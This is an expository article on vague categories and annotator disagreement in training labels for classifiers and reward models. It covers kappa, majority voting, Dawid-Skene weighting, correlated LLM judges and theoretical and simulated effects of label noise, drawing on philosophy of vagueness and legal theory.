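# Vague Categories and Annotator Error in Training Data for Classifiers and Reward Models

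## What a vague category is and how it differs from annotator error

A vague category, in machine learning, is a class such as "harassment" or "toxic comment" whose definition leaves annotators unsure where the class ends. Such classes matter because most classifiers learn by supervised training. A developer collects items (messages, images, chatbot answers), writes a guideline that defines the categories, and asks several annotators to label each item. Where the labels differ, the developer usually keeps the most common one. Training then adjusts a model to match those labels, which are its only information about what the developer meant by "harassment". Afterwards, the model labels items that no person has seen.

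*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a survey of work on toxic online comments, describes majority voting as standard practice and traces it to the belief that each comment has one correct label. For *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They found that teams often treat the majority's choice as a "silver label", a stand-in for the truth when there is no "gold label" from an expert.

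A reward model learns to score any answer by training on comparisons, in which annotators mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers then use the scores to train another model, such as a chatbot, to give answers that score well. "Better" is at least as hard to define as "harassment".

### Five reasons why two annotators differ

In a constructed example, annotators apply the guideline "Harassment is abusive language aimed at an individual" to the message "Minister Hale is too dim to run a bus stop, let alone a transport ministry." One annotator labels the message as harassment and another does not.

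The simplest cause is a slip, where the annotator hits the wrong key or is tired after hundreds of messages that day. This is annotator noise. The same person would probably choose differently tomorrow, so a second look or a few more annotators will remove it.

A stable bias can produce the same pair of labels. One annotator may vote for Hale's party and be quicker to see abuse when its ministers are the target. Zhang and colleagues describe the same habit in sports fans, who may call an insult toxic when it targets their own team but not when it targets a rival. They also describe annotators who save time by scanning for swear words. Asking a biased annotator to look again doesn't help, because they will repeat the label. Retraining or dropping the annotator might help, as might recruiting people with opposite leanings.

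Item ambiguity occurs when the message itself is unclear. Hale may have written it himself as a joke, or the sender may be quoting an insult to object to it. Neither annotator can tell, so each guesses. The solution is to show them the rest of the thread or, if that isn't possible, to leave the item out. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, where nobody can judge whether the text is hate speech without knowing who wrote it.

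None of these fixes resolves a disagreement about values. Both annotators know who wrote the message and understand that the guideline asks whether the language is abusive, but one thinks that calling a minister dim is abuse and the other thinks ministers should put up with it. The developer can keep both answers, choose whose judgement counts, or tell annotators to set their own views aside and apply a written standard. The last option is called prescriptive annotation, whereas descriptive annotation asks for the annotator's own view.

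Or the guideline may not mention public figures. One annotator reads "an individual" as anyone, and the other assumes that attacks on office-holders don't count as harassment. This is an underspecified definition. Both annotators would follow a rule about public figures if they had one, so adding one sentence removes the disagreement: "Criticism of how a public official does the job is not harassment, however rude."

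Published taxonomies make these distinctions differently, which affects what a study can find. Harvey and colleagues distinguish gaps in the instructions, which they call ambiguity, from gaps in the data, which they call impossibility. Zhang and colleagues treat missing context as a special case of "template ambiguity", their term for instructions that do not define the right choice. As *Beyond Consensus* (2026) summarises it, an earlier scheme by Sandri and colleagues has categories for sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, but none for a faulty guideline. Someone using that scheme will probably classify the disagreement over the Hale message as ambiguity or subjectivity, and may never question the definition.

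Zhang and colleagues also differ from Harvey and colleagues on value disagreement. They call it irreducible because it stays constant however much context, expertise or time the annotators get. Harvey and colleagues list better instructions and a refined labelling scheme as remedies, the same two they list for a gap in the instructions. Both can be right, because an instruction can make annotators apply a standard they dislike, which changes their labels but not their opinions.

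*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) instead divides disagreement into random and systematic, and counts both ambiguous codebooks and annotators' stable biases as systematic sources. This division may matter more for training, because a model can learn a consistent pattern of error and repeat it on new items, whether the error came from the annotator or the guideline.

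Labels alone do not show whether annotators disagreed because a category is vague or because someone made an error, so someone has to examine the disagreements. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, annotators reviewed and sorted their own disagreements. Depending on the question, they had originally chosen exactly the same answers on 34% to 82% of comments. After they corrected errors and set aside answers that differed without conflicting, the figure was at least 72% on every question. They classed most of the remaining disagreements as subjective, usually because two people had read the comment differently and each accepted the other's reading as valid. This sorting relies on the annotators' own accounts, and people may be reluctant to call their own label a mistake.

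Harvey and colleagues recommend two cheaper checks: letting annotators mark an item as impossible to label, which picks out items that lack information, and having the same annotator label the same item again later. They cite a count that found repeat labelling in only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics. Repeat labelling should catch slips. Harvey and colleagues hope it will also separate unclear instructions from subjectivity, but this seems doubtful, since an annotator who has privately decided that attacks on ministers are acceptable will probably decide the same next month.

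Misjudging the cause of disagreement harms annotators as well as the data. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated all low-agreement labels as errors and refused to pay large numbers of workers, although widespread disagreement is more likely caused by the instructions or the items.

### Underspecified, vague and contested

Adding a sentence to the annotation guideline can settle some unclear boundaries, but not all. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* gives an example of one it can settle. In a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", annotators may tag "Berlin" as a location or as an organisation. They understand the sentence, but the guideline has no rule for city names that stand for governments. Adding that rule solves the problem.

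Vagueness, as philosophers use the word, is harder to remove. The standard illustration is the heap, or sorites, paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) sets out step by step. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, then two do not; if two do not, then three do not, and so on. Each step seems true because adding a single grain does not seem enough to turn a non-heap into a heap, yet after enough steps it follows that a million grains do not make a heap. Some philosophers, the epistemicists, reply that a sharp boundary exists but nobody can know where it lies. Most hold that in the middle region there is no fact to know. Under either theory, an annotator cannot know whether a case in that region belongs to the category.

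"Harassment" has a middle region of this kind. If a hundred messages to Hale ran from "your plan is poor" to open abuse, each slightly harsher than the last, no ruling about public figures would locate the message at which abuse begins. We can expect people's answers to change gradually across the series. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* illustrates this with "tall": if the threshold for a tall man varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, a man of 175 cm counts as tall with a probability of about 16%, a man of 180 cm with 50%, and a man of 185 cm with 84%.

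The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes vagueness from ordinary lack of information. A boy may be a borderline case of "obese" only because people are judging by eye, and a measurement may settle it. This is a relative borderline case, where the question is clear but the means of answering it are incomplete. In an absolute borderline case, the question itself is incomplete, and no inquiry will help. One can always stipulate a cut-off, but the entry warns that this changes the topic to something that only sounds the same. The warning matters less for a guideline than for philosophy, because developers may define a label however they like. But "harassment" in the dataset then becomes a technical term, and people who read the classifier's output will take it for the everyday word.

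Contested concepts are a different case. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, notes that people who argue over whether a painting is in oils or tempera agree on what the words mean, but people who argue over whether it is a work of art may not, and each side has respectable reasons for its own use of the term. He imagines a championship without points or judges, in which every team bowls in its own style, some for speed and some for accuracy, and each team's supporters insist that it plays the game best. A concept is contested in this sense only if it credits some valued achievement, the achievement has several parts that people can rank differently, the achievement is open to change as circumstances change, and each party knows that others contest its use of the concept. Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, argues that disagreement is a defining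 feature of such concepts and that sharper definitions will not remove it.

"Harassment" fits Gallie's conditions only by analogy, since people use the word to condemn, not to praise. "Fair" or "good", as annotators apply them to answers for a reward model, fit better. Gallie also considers whether a supposedly contested concept might be two concepts under one name, so that the teams in his example are really playing different games. He answers that they share one concept if they all derive their play from an exemplar whose authority they all accept. A labelling team can roughly test for two concepts by replacing "harassment" with separate labels for "rude" and "threatening". If that ends the argument, the annotators had been talking about two things. If they go on arguing, a written ruling may still produce uniform labels, but whoever writes the guideline will face the same dispute.

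### Why no guideline settles every case

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule forbidding vehicles in a park to explain why gaps keep opening in written rules. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or aeroplanes. In a 1957 lecture, Hart said that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it. He argued this more fully in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961).

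Hart argues that rules for interpreting "vehicle" would reduce the doubt but not end it, because those rules also use general words that need interpreting. A second difficulty is that rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aim is partly unformed. When they banned cars, they decided that quiet was worth the loss of cars, but they had not decided whether it was also worth the loss of a child's electric toy car, because nobody had thought of one. Whoever rules on the toy car is therefore making a new choice. Rule-makers can avoid such choices by fixing a rigid list of features in advance, but then they settle future cases "in the dark", including cases they would have wanted to let through.

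The sentence about public officials settles the Hale message but raises new questions, as Hart would predict. It leaves unclear whether a parish councillor or a head teacher is a public official, and whether mocking a minister's stammer during a speech counts as criticism of "how a public official does the job". These questions are narrower than the old one and probably rarer, so the sentence is still an improvement. Image datasets raise the same type of question, such as whether a person on a bicycle is a pedestrian.

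Hart's argument is about future cases. A team could in principle rule on every disputed message in a finished set of ten thousand, but the classifier will still have to label new messages. How well a guideline can handle new cases depends on the category. Hart notes that a rule against killing works well because few circumstances change our view of a killing and the exceptions are fairly simple to state.

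The American legal theorist Lon Fuller thought that Hart had conceded too little. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked about a working army truck that some citizens want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a "vehicle" in the ordinary sense, but it is unclear whether the rule should keep it out. He also imagined a rule against sleeping in railway stations, under which police arrest two people. One is a passenger who nodded off upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., and the other is a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. The passenger was the only one asleep, but the rule aims to stop what the other man was doing. According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller read Hart as claiming that the ordinary meaning of single words fixes the core of a rule. Whether or not that reading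 was fair, the examples suggest that a guideline should state what a label is for as well as what it covers. Even then, annotators will sometimes face a case for which the purpose itself is undecided.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

Annotation teams mostly judge their labels by inter-annotator agreement. The raw percentage flatters them when one label is much commoner than the other, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes as one of the most widely used measures, corrects for this:

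$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here P_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

Suppose two annotators label 100 messages as follows.

| | B: harassment | B: not harassment |
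|---|---|---|
| **A: harassment** | 10 | 5 |
| **A: not harassment** | 10 | 75 |

They agree on 85 messages, so P_o is 0.85. Annotator A uses "harassment" 15% of the time and B 20%, so by chance both would choose it on 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 of the messages, and both would reject it on 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. P_e is therefore 0.71, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48. If the 15 disagreements stayed the same but the 85 agreements were split into 45 "harassment" and 40 "not harassment", P_e would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.70. This sensitivity to the mix of labels is one reason James warns against reading kappa without context.

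Kappa also gives no hint of the cause. Those 15 disagreements could be 15 slips, or 15 messages about politicians.

Agreement is evidence that a measurement is reliable, meaning that repeating it gives the same result. A reliable measurement may still not be valid, meaning that it may not capture what its makers intended. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. James points out that high agreement can come from an oversimplified or biased guideline, and that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the material. If the harassment guideline read "any message that contains a swear word", kappa would be close to 1, but the labels would be poor. Zhang and colleagues quote two comments that toxicity classifiers got wrong in roughly this way. The classifiers classified "She looks like a horse" as harmless and flagged an apology in which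 the writer swore at himself.

An underspecified definition can produce the same result without anyone noticing. If all the annotators read "an individual" as including ministers, but the developer meant only private citizens, they will all give the Hale message the same wrong label.

Teams sometimes knowingly give up validity for agreement. One researcher told Harvey and colleagues about coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as repeated claims that a woman had wanted sex. Coders could not agree on whether an exchange full of interruptions counted as one instance or three, so the team enlarged the unit of text, expecting agreement to improve. Coders then counted a claim once even when jurors might have heard it several times in one exchange. The researcher said the repetition was part of what made the claim matter.

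## Theory and simulation: which labelling errors average out

Developers ask several annotators to label each item because unrelated errors tend to cancel. Suppose that each annotator independently mislabels 20% of messages. A majority of five is wrong only when at least three annotators mislabel the same message, which happens on 5.8% of messages. With 25 annotators, the majority is wrong on fewer than 0.1%.

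Errors caused by a gap in the guideline may not average out. Suppose that no annotator makes a careless mistake, but the harassment guideline does not mention public officials. The developer meant to leave out insults to ministers, while 70% of the available annotators assume that such insults count. On messages where the two readings give different labels, a majority of five annotators is wrong 84% of the time and a majority of 25 is wrong 98% of the time. Adding annotators makes these labels worse because a larger group is more likely to reach the same majority view as the whole pool, and that view is wrong here.

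| Chance that one annotator's label is wrong | Majority of 5 wrong | Majority of 25 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8% | 0.04% |
| 30% | 16% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% | 98% |

If the readings differ on a tenth of all messages, one annotator mislabels 7% of the dataset on average, a majority vote of five mislabels 8.4%, and a majority vote of 25 mislabels 9.8%. Any two annotators would still agree on about 96% of messages, so a routine agreement check would probably miss these errors.

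These figures assume a fresh draw of annotators for every message. In practice, the same five people may label everything. There is an 84% chance that at least three of them hold the unintended reading, in which case every affected message gets the wrong label. Otherwise, every affected message gets the right one. The average error rate is the same as with fresh draws.

*In Search of Ambiguity* (2021), a paper on clarifying guidelines for crowd workers, states that voting easily resolves infrequent, independent mistakes but can amplify a bias that workers share.

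### Three patterns that more labels may not remove

The 70% example shows a shared default reading, in which most annotators fill a gap in the guideline the same way as each other but differently from the developer.

When individual readings are stable, each annotator fills the gap in the guideline in their own way and sticks to it. More labels per message help if most of the pool reads the guideline as intended. When 30% do not, a majority vote of five annotators gets 16% of the affected messages wrong, and a vote of 25 gets 2% wrong. But many datasets have fewer labels per message. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009), in *Learning with Annotation Noise*, note that projects in computational linguistics often have two people label a small sample to measure agreement and one person label the rest. The training data then contain one person's reading. They cite work by Reidsma and op den Akker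 in which a model picked up one annotator's biases and did worse on labels from another.

Annotators may also agree on clear messages but have no settled reading of borderline ones, so each of them more or less flips a coin. A majority of fair coin-flips is itself a fair coin-flip, whether it comes from five people or 25. The labels on these messages look like pure chance, but they are concentrated in the borderline cases. Those might all be messages that mix criticism of a policy with contempt for the person behind it, so a model gets no usable signal about that whole type of message.

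### Weighting annotators by their reliability

A majority vote counts every annotator equally. Dawid and Skene proposed a more refined method in 1979. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts that they designed it to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. The method has been a standard tool for crowdsourced labels ever since.

The method describes each annotator by a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each label to items of each true class. Nobody knows the true classes at the start, so an algorithm guesses them, estimates every annotator's matrix from the guess, uses the matrices to improve the guess, and repeats. To combine the votes it multiplies probabilities, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out:

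$$\Pr(k_1,\dots,k_M \mid y=c)=\prod_{m=1}^{M}\Pr(k_m\mid y=c)$$

Here y is the true label and k_m is the answer of annotator m. Multiplying is valid only if the annotators' errors are independent given the true label. If two people each wrongly flag 10% of harmless messages, the model predicts that 1% of harmless messages will be flagged by both.

Under that assumption, the Dawid–Skene method can handle cases that majority voting can't. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives the example of a crowd made up mostly of spammers, who outvote the few experts. The method identifies those experts. It can also correct for one annotator who is too quick to label things as harassment.

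The assumption that annotators err independently fails when they share a reading of the guideline. Suppose the algorithm has estimated that each of ten annotators catches 90% of harassment and wrongly flags 10% of harmless messages. An insult to a minister gets seven votes for "harassment" and three against. Each vote for harassment multiplies the odds by nine and each vote against divides them by nine, so together the votes multiply the odds by 9⁴, or 6,561. If one message in five is harassment, the final odds are about 1,640 to 1. But the seven votes come from the same reading of the guideline, so together they are hardly better evidence than one. In the next round of estimation, the three annotators who read the guideline as the developer intended appear to miss real harassment, so the algorithm gives their votes less weight.

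*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates* describes a related failure. When a dataset contains two types of item and some workers are expert in only one type, the Dawid–Skene method gives those workers most of the weight and mislabels items of the other type. Majority voting relies on fewer assumptions and does better in this case.

Language models that work as annotators show how much correlated errors can matter. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had ten models judge 1,133 pairs of answers and measured an average correlation of 0.206 between the errors of any two. The usual formula for the number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth is

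$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation. For ten judges this comes to about 3.5, and the figure applies even when all ten agree. At the same correlation a hundred judges would be worth 4.7, and no number of judges would be worth more than 4.9. Using different model families or different styles of prompt did not eliminate the shared errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models amounted to about 2.2 independent votes, and tested whether more sophisticated ways of combining their votes could help. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the Dawid–Skene method got 70.7% of labels right and a simple majority vote got 72.0%. On another dataset, Dawid–Skene beat the majority vote by just under a percentage point. On three of the four datasets, the best single model beat every method of combining the models.

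Errors can be correlated because some items are hard for everyone, or because labellers share a misreading. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the best judges concentrated their errors on the same hard items. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) points towards shared misreadings. On its labelling tasks, large language models had far more mistakes in common than chance would produce. The paper attributes this to the models drawing category boundaries in similar places, probably because they learned them from similar training data. RoBERTa, a smaller model that relied more on the labelled examples for the task, shared fewer mistakes with them.

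### Training as a second vote

Labelling errors partly average out even with one label per item, because a model learns from many similar items at once. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (Drory, Avidan and colleagues, 2018) compared image-recognition networks with a much simpler method, which gives a new image the most common label among the training images most like it. The networks behaved in much the same way, in effect taking a vote among similar training images.

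Networks tolerate random labelling errors better than concentrated ones. Drory and colleagues changed 20% of the labels in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When they scattered the wrong labels at random, the network still classified nearly 100% of test images correctly. When they changed the same number of labels in concentrated groups, giving each group a single wrong label, accuracy fell to about 80%. They give the example of an annotator who sorts pictures into cats and dogs and marks every poodle as a cat. A new poodle most resembles other poodles, which all have the wrong label.

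A shared default reading about ministers works like the poodle example. If annotators each have their own stable reading, the outcome should depend on how the developer assigns the messages. If the developer assigns them at random, different annotators will label similar messages, and the model will learn the most common reading. If one annotator gets all the political messages, the model will learn that person's reading, even if nobody else shares it.

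### Accuracy scores that reward the error

Developers usually test a model on items held back from training and labelled by the same annotators. If those labels share the errors in the training data, the model scores higher by repeating those errors. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) used a simulation to find out when this happens, because the true labels are known in a simulation.

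One simulation generated 3,000 samples, each with one feature and one of five labels, and varied how strongly the feature predicted the label. It then corrupted the labels to imitate a human annotator, in 200 versions with kappa ranging from 0 to 1. For each version, a neural network was trained on the corrupted labels of 2,000 samples and tested on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the true ones.

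When the labelling errors were random, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. It had not learned the errors, so some of its apparent mistakes were correct answers on mislabelled test examples. A developer who had only the corrupted labels would underestimate the network's accuracy.

The result reversed when the simulated annotator overused the least frequent of the five labels, and measured accuracy could then exceed true accuracy. The network learned to overuse that label too, and its errors were counted as correct when they matched the corrupted test labels. The weaker the relationship between the feature and the label, the higher the kappa at which this could happen. When the relationship was very strong, it happened only below a kappa of about 0.55. For moderate and strong relationships, it already happened between 0.67 and 0.8, a range the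 field regarded as tolerable. For a weak relationship, it could happen above 0.8, the usual threshold for good data. A likely reason is that when the feature reveals little about the true label, the annotator's habit is the easiest pattern to learn.

The simulation is small and artificial, and Reidsma and Carletta point out that real annotators mix random and systematic errors. But they consider overuse of a label realistic. In conversation transcripts, for example, "Yeah" can signal agreement or merely show that someone is listening, and an annotator can easily come to favour one label.

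*Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) found a similar problem in deep networks. When wrong labels depended on what the images looked like, the networks performed about as well on noisy validation data as in training, but much worse on a test set with correct labels. A developer with only the noisy data would have had little reason to suspect this drop in performance.

Researchers who use labels to estimate an effect face the same danger. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated a study in which the true effect of a treatment was 1.0. Labels with random errors shrank the estimate to about 0.62. Two other simulated annotators were more accurate overall, but their errors were systematic and distorted the estimate more.

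Reidsma and Carletta suggest testing for such patterns by taking only the items on which two annotators disagreed and checking whether one annotator's label predicts the other's. If one annotator tends to label rhetorical questions as yes/no questions and the other labels them correctly, the same pair of labels will recur. Such a link means that the disagreements contain a pattern a model could learn. Finding no link is less conclusive, because the sample labelled by both annotators may be too small to show one.

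The test also cannot detect a default reading that annotators share, because it produces no disagreement to examine. It does not work for a yes/no category such as harassment either, because when two annotators disagree, one answer always determines the other. For such categories, a developer can instead count how often each annotator said "yes" when they disagreed. A lopsided count suggests a stable difference between the two annotators.

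### Coin-flips on hard items

The most developed theory for borderline cases comes from two 2009 papers. In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) divide items into easy ones, on which all annotators agree, and hard ones, which each annotator labels by an independent coin flip. The coin may be biased, and the bias can differ between annotators.

Under this model, kappa roughly estimates the share of easy items, provided that the labels are about equally common among easy and hard items. A kappa of 0.8 therefore means that about 20% of the data are hard. Some hard items remain after the disagreements are removed, because coin flips sometimes match. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items and disagree on 100. Fair coins match half the time, so probably about 200 items were hard, and about 100 of those are among the 900 agreed items. That is about 11%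 of the agreed items, and Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate with 95% confidence that the share is at most 13.8%.

Adding annotators helps if the developer uses them to find hard items rather than to take a majority vote. If a third annotator is added and all three must agree, the upper limit on the share of hard items among the agreed items falls to 7.7%. In another of the paper's examples, five annotators agree unanimously on only 660 of 1,000 items, and kappa is about 0.64, which many teams would reject as too low. But at most 5% of those 660 items are hard, so they are cleaner than the 900 items on which the pair with a kappa of 0.8 agreed.

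The model does not account for a default reading that annotators share, so if every annotator misreads the guideline in the same way, the affected items count as easy.

Beigman and Beigman Klebanov then asked whether hard items in the training data could make a model fail on easy ones. Their term "hard case bias" means the share of easy test items that a model misclassifies for this reason. They analyse linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, and look for the most damaging arrangement of items.

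A classifier that minimises "0-1 loss" makes as few mistakes as possible on the training data. The worst arrangement for it puts the hard items in a band beside the true boundary, with a few easy items between the band and the boundary. If 15% of 10,000 items are hard and each hard item is labelled by a coin flip, the 1,500 labels will rarely split evenly. The difference between the two label counts has a standard deviation of √1,500, or about 39, so one label could easily outnumber the other by 77. The classifier can then make fewer mistakes by moving its boundary to the far side of the band, even if that misclassifies up to 77 easy items, or about 1% of them.

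In general, this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of items. With a million items and the same share of hard ones, it would be about 0.1%. For this type of classifier, coin-flip labels on borderline cases therefore average out in the sense that they stop damaging the classification of clear cases, although the borderline cases themselves stay unsettled.

But minimising 0-1 loss takes too much computation on large datasets, so developers use other methods. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov analysed one that was popular at the time, the voted perceptron. It processes the items one by one and moves its boundary whenever it misclassifies one. The further the item lies on the wrong side, the more the boundary moves. To classify a new item, it takes a vote among all the boundaries it has held.

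In the damaging arrangement, the hard items lie far out on the positive side, and about half of them get negative labels by chance. Each of these negative labels can move the boundary far into the positive side. The boundary is therefore in the wrong place most of the time, and the vote misclassifies a constant share of the easy items, however large the dataset.

Both results describe worst cases. The perceptron result also assumes simplified dynamics, in which the boundary can slide back and forth but never turn. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov argue, but do not prove, that this approximates the real algorithm well in their arrangement. That arrangement places the hardest items furthest from the boundary, which seems odd, although a model's features may not reflect what people find hard.

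Some evidence suggests that real datasets contain hard items of this type. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman collected 20 labels for each of 800 sentence pairs from 441 crowd workers, who judged whether one sentence implied the other (*Some Empirical Evidence for Annotation Noise in a Benchmarked Dataset*, 2010). A model with only two types of item fitted the labels poorly, even when it allowed for differences between annotators. A model with three types fitted well and put about 20% of the pairs in a group where each annotator said "yes" with a probability of 0.55.

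Such counts can't show that anyone flipped a coin, though, because they would look the same if 55% of the workers held one stable reading and 45% held the other. Asking the same people again would help to separate the two explanations. In earlier work on metaphor by the same researchers, some annotators retracted their own labels when they looked again four to eight weeks later, which fits the coin-flip account better.

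### When the error rate depends on the item

Later theory drops the division into easy and hard items and lets every item have its own error rate. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, studied the case where an item x has its label flipped with probability ρ(x), whichever of the two labels is correct. Let p(x) be the probability that the correct label for such an item is "harassment", and q(x) the probability that its observed label is. Their formula for q(x) then rearranges to

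$$q(x)-\tfrac12=\bigl(1-2\rho(x)\bigr)\bigl(p(x)-\tfrac12\bigr)$$

As long as ρ(x) is below one half, both sides have the same sign as p(x) − ½. The more probable label then stays the same, so a model that learns to predict the observed labels also learns the correct ones. The signal disappears when ρ(x) is one half and reverses above that, as with the insults to ministers, where ρ is 0.7. The table of majority votes shows the same pattern.

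The guarantee for error rates below one half holds only if the model is flexible enough to represent the best classifier. Menon and colleagues cite a result by Long and Servedio that even purely random errors can make some linear classifiers little better than guessing. The guarantee also covers only the plain error rate and fails for measures such as the F-score and balanced error, which developers often prefer for rare categories like harassment.

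Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, extended the analysis to any number of classes and to errors that depend on both the item and its true label. They measure how much of the original signal survives at each item. In the two-class case above, this measure equals 1 − 2ρ(x), or zero if that is negative. Where it is positive, more data can make up for the errors. Their bound implies that a developer needs about 2.8 times as many items for the same precision if 60% of the signal survives, and just over six times as many if 40% survives.

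More data doesn't help where the observed labels carry no signal about the intended answer. If the observed labels favour the wrong answer on a share ε of items, in the worst case no method that sees only those labels can keep its extra error below ε/2 for two classes. Ordinary training that ignores the problem has an extra error of at most about ε, so elaborate corrections can't improve on it much. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) reached a similar conclusion, with a lower bound proportional to the noise level. If most annotators misread the guideline on 10% of messages, no algorithm can be relied on to recover the intended labels from the data alone. The developer needs another source of information, such as a clearer guideline or a set of items they have labelled personally.

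### Tests on neural networks

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many wrong labels a classifier can tolerate before it fails, and checks the results on small neural networks with artificial data. If wrong labels are spread evenly over all classes, accuracy holds up until the error rate reaches (c − 1)/c for c classes, which is 90% for ten classes. If annotators confuse each class with one other class, the limit falls to 50%. When errors depended on the individual item, accuracy could drop significantly with only 10% or 20% of labels wrong.

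In their tests, accuracy fell most when they flipped the labels of the clearest examples of a class, rather than those near the true boundary, because this created a new boundary in the wrong place. If the same holds for text, annotators who all misread plain insults to a minister may do more harm than annotators who guess on the same number of borderline remarks.

Oyen and colleagues found less dramatic results on real images when they tested four methods for coping with wrong labels on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With 20% of labels wrong, each method's scores differed by less than two percentage points between errors that depended on the class and errors that depended on the individual image. Larger gaps appeared at 40%, usually with lower scores when the errors depended on the image, and no method was best throughout.

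Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, ran a comparable test on text. They trained a classifier on 2,818 synthetic messages for tasks such as sending a support request to the right department. With clean labels, its accuracy was 86.9%. Changing 20% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while changing 20% to the option most easily confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. In theory, enough data would make up the loss, because 20% is far below the 50% limit, but a few thousand messages evidently were not enough. Each figure comes from a single training run. Khan and Misri also chose the confusable options by looking at mistakes on the test items, which may have exaggerated the difference.

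The most encouraging result concerns real human errors. Zhu and colleagues used a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by crowd workers, in which 40% of the labels were wrong. They estimated that a wrong label was more probable than the right one for at most about 4% of images. A simple classifier that used features from a large pretrained model, and was trained on those labels with no correction for the errors, reached 95.7% accuracy.

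Those workers sorted photographs into classes such as cats and trucks. People seldom dispute the definitions of these classes, and the dataset's original labels can serve as an answer key. For "harassment", a developer must decide what the right labels are before estimating an equivalent of that 4%.

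## Statistical studies that separate the sources of disagreement

In a simulation, researchers choose the errors and observe their effects, but with real labels they have to infer the likely causes of disagreement from its pattern. This requires more than one label per item. Some datasets record who gave each label, and in a few of these the same people labeled the items twice.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapted a model from survey research and psychological testing, where statisticians have long treated an answer as a true value plus error. They split the error into three parts:

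$$Y^*_{ijt}=\mu_j+\beta_j+\rho_i+\sigma_{ijt}$$

Here μ_j stands for the true label of item j. Y* is a score for annotator i on occasion t, and a higher score means better odds of a correct label. The other terms raise or lower the score:

- β_j is the difficulty of the item. In "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", no reader can be sure whether the bird or the cage talks.
- ρ_i is the annotator's stable tendency. Someone who knows little medicine will keep misjudging claims about vitamin D.
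- σ_ijt is whatever changes between occasions. A tired annotator may mark "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as false after marking it as true the day before.

The annotator term resembles the reliability estimates in the Dawid–Skene method, but Chew and colleagues want to explain the errors rather than recover the correct labels.

This version assumes that each item has one true label. A second version adds a term, δ_ij, for how annotator i consistently reads item j. For example, one annotator may always find "You're being ridiculous" offensive while another never does, and neither is wrong by their own standard.

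Neither version has a term for the guideline, so the effect of a gap in the harassment guideline would depend on how annotators deal with it. If they all guess about insults to ministers, the item term grows. If each annotator settles on a reading, the gap shows up in δ. If nearly all settle on the same unintended reading, the gap does not show up at all, because their consensus is treated as the "true" label.

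### Annotators who judge their own labels

Chew and colleagues tested the model on a dataset from *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024). In its task, natural language inference, annotators read one sentence, the premise, and decide whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is true given the premise (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral).

Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four annotators, most of them Master's students in computational linguistics, label 500 items and write a one-sentence reason for each label. Annotators could give an item more than one label. At least a month later, each annotator judged whether the reasons for all 1,933 labels made sense, including their own, without seeing who had written them. The researchers count a label as an error if none of the people who gave it judged their own reason to make sense. They count every other label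 as legitimate variation, even if an item has two or three.

In one item, the premise says that the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis says that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no upper limit, and both later stood by this reason. One chose entailment and one chose contradiction, but each later rejected their own reason, so neutral was the only label not counted as an error. Two of the other three annotators had accepted the reason for contradiction, however, so contradiction counts as an error only because the annotator who chose it changed their mind.

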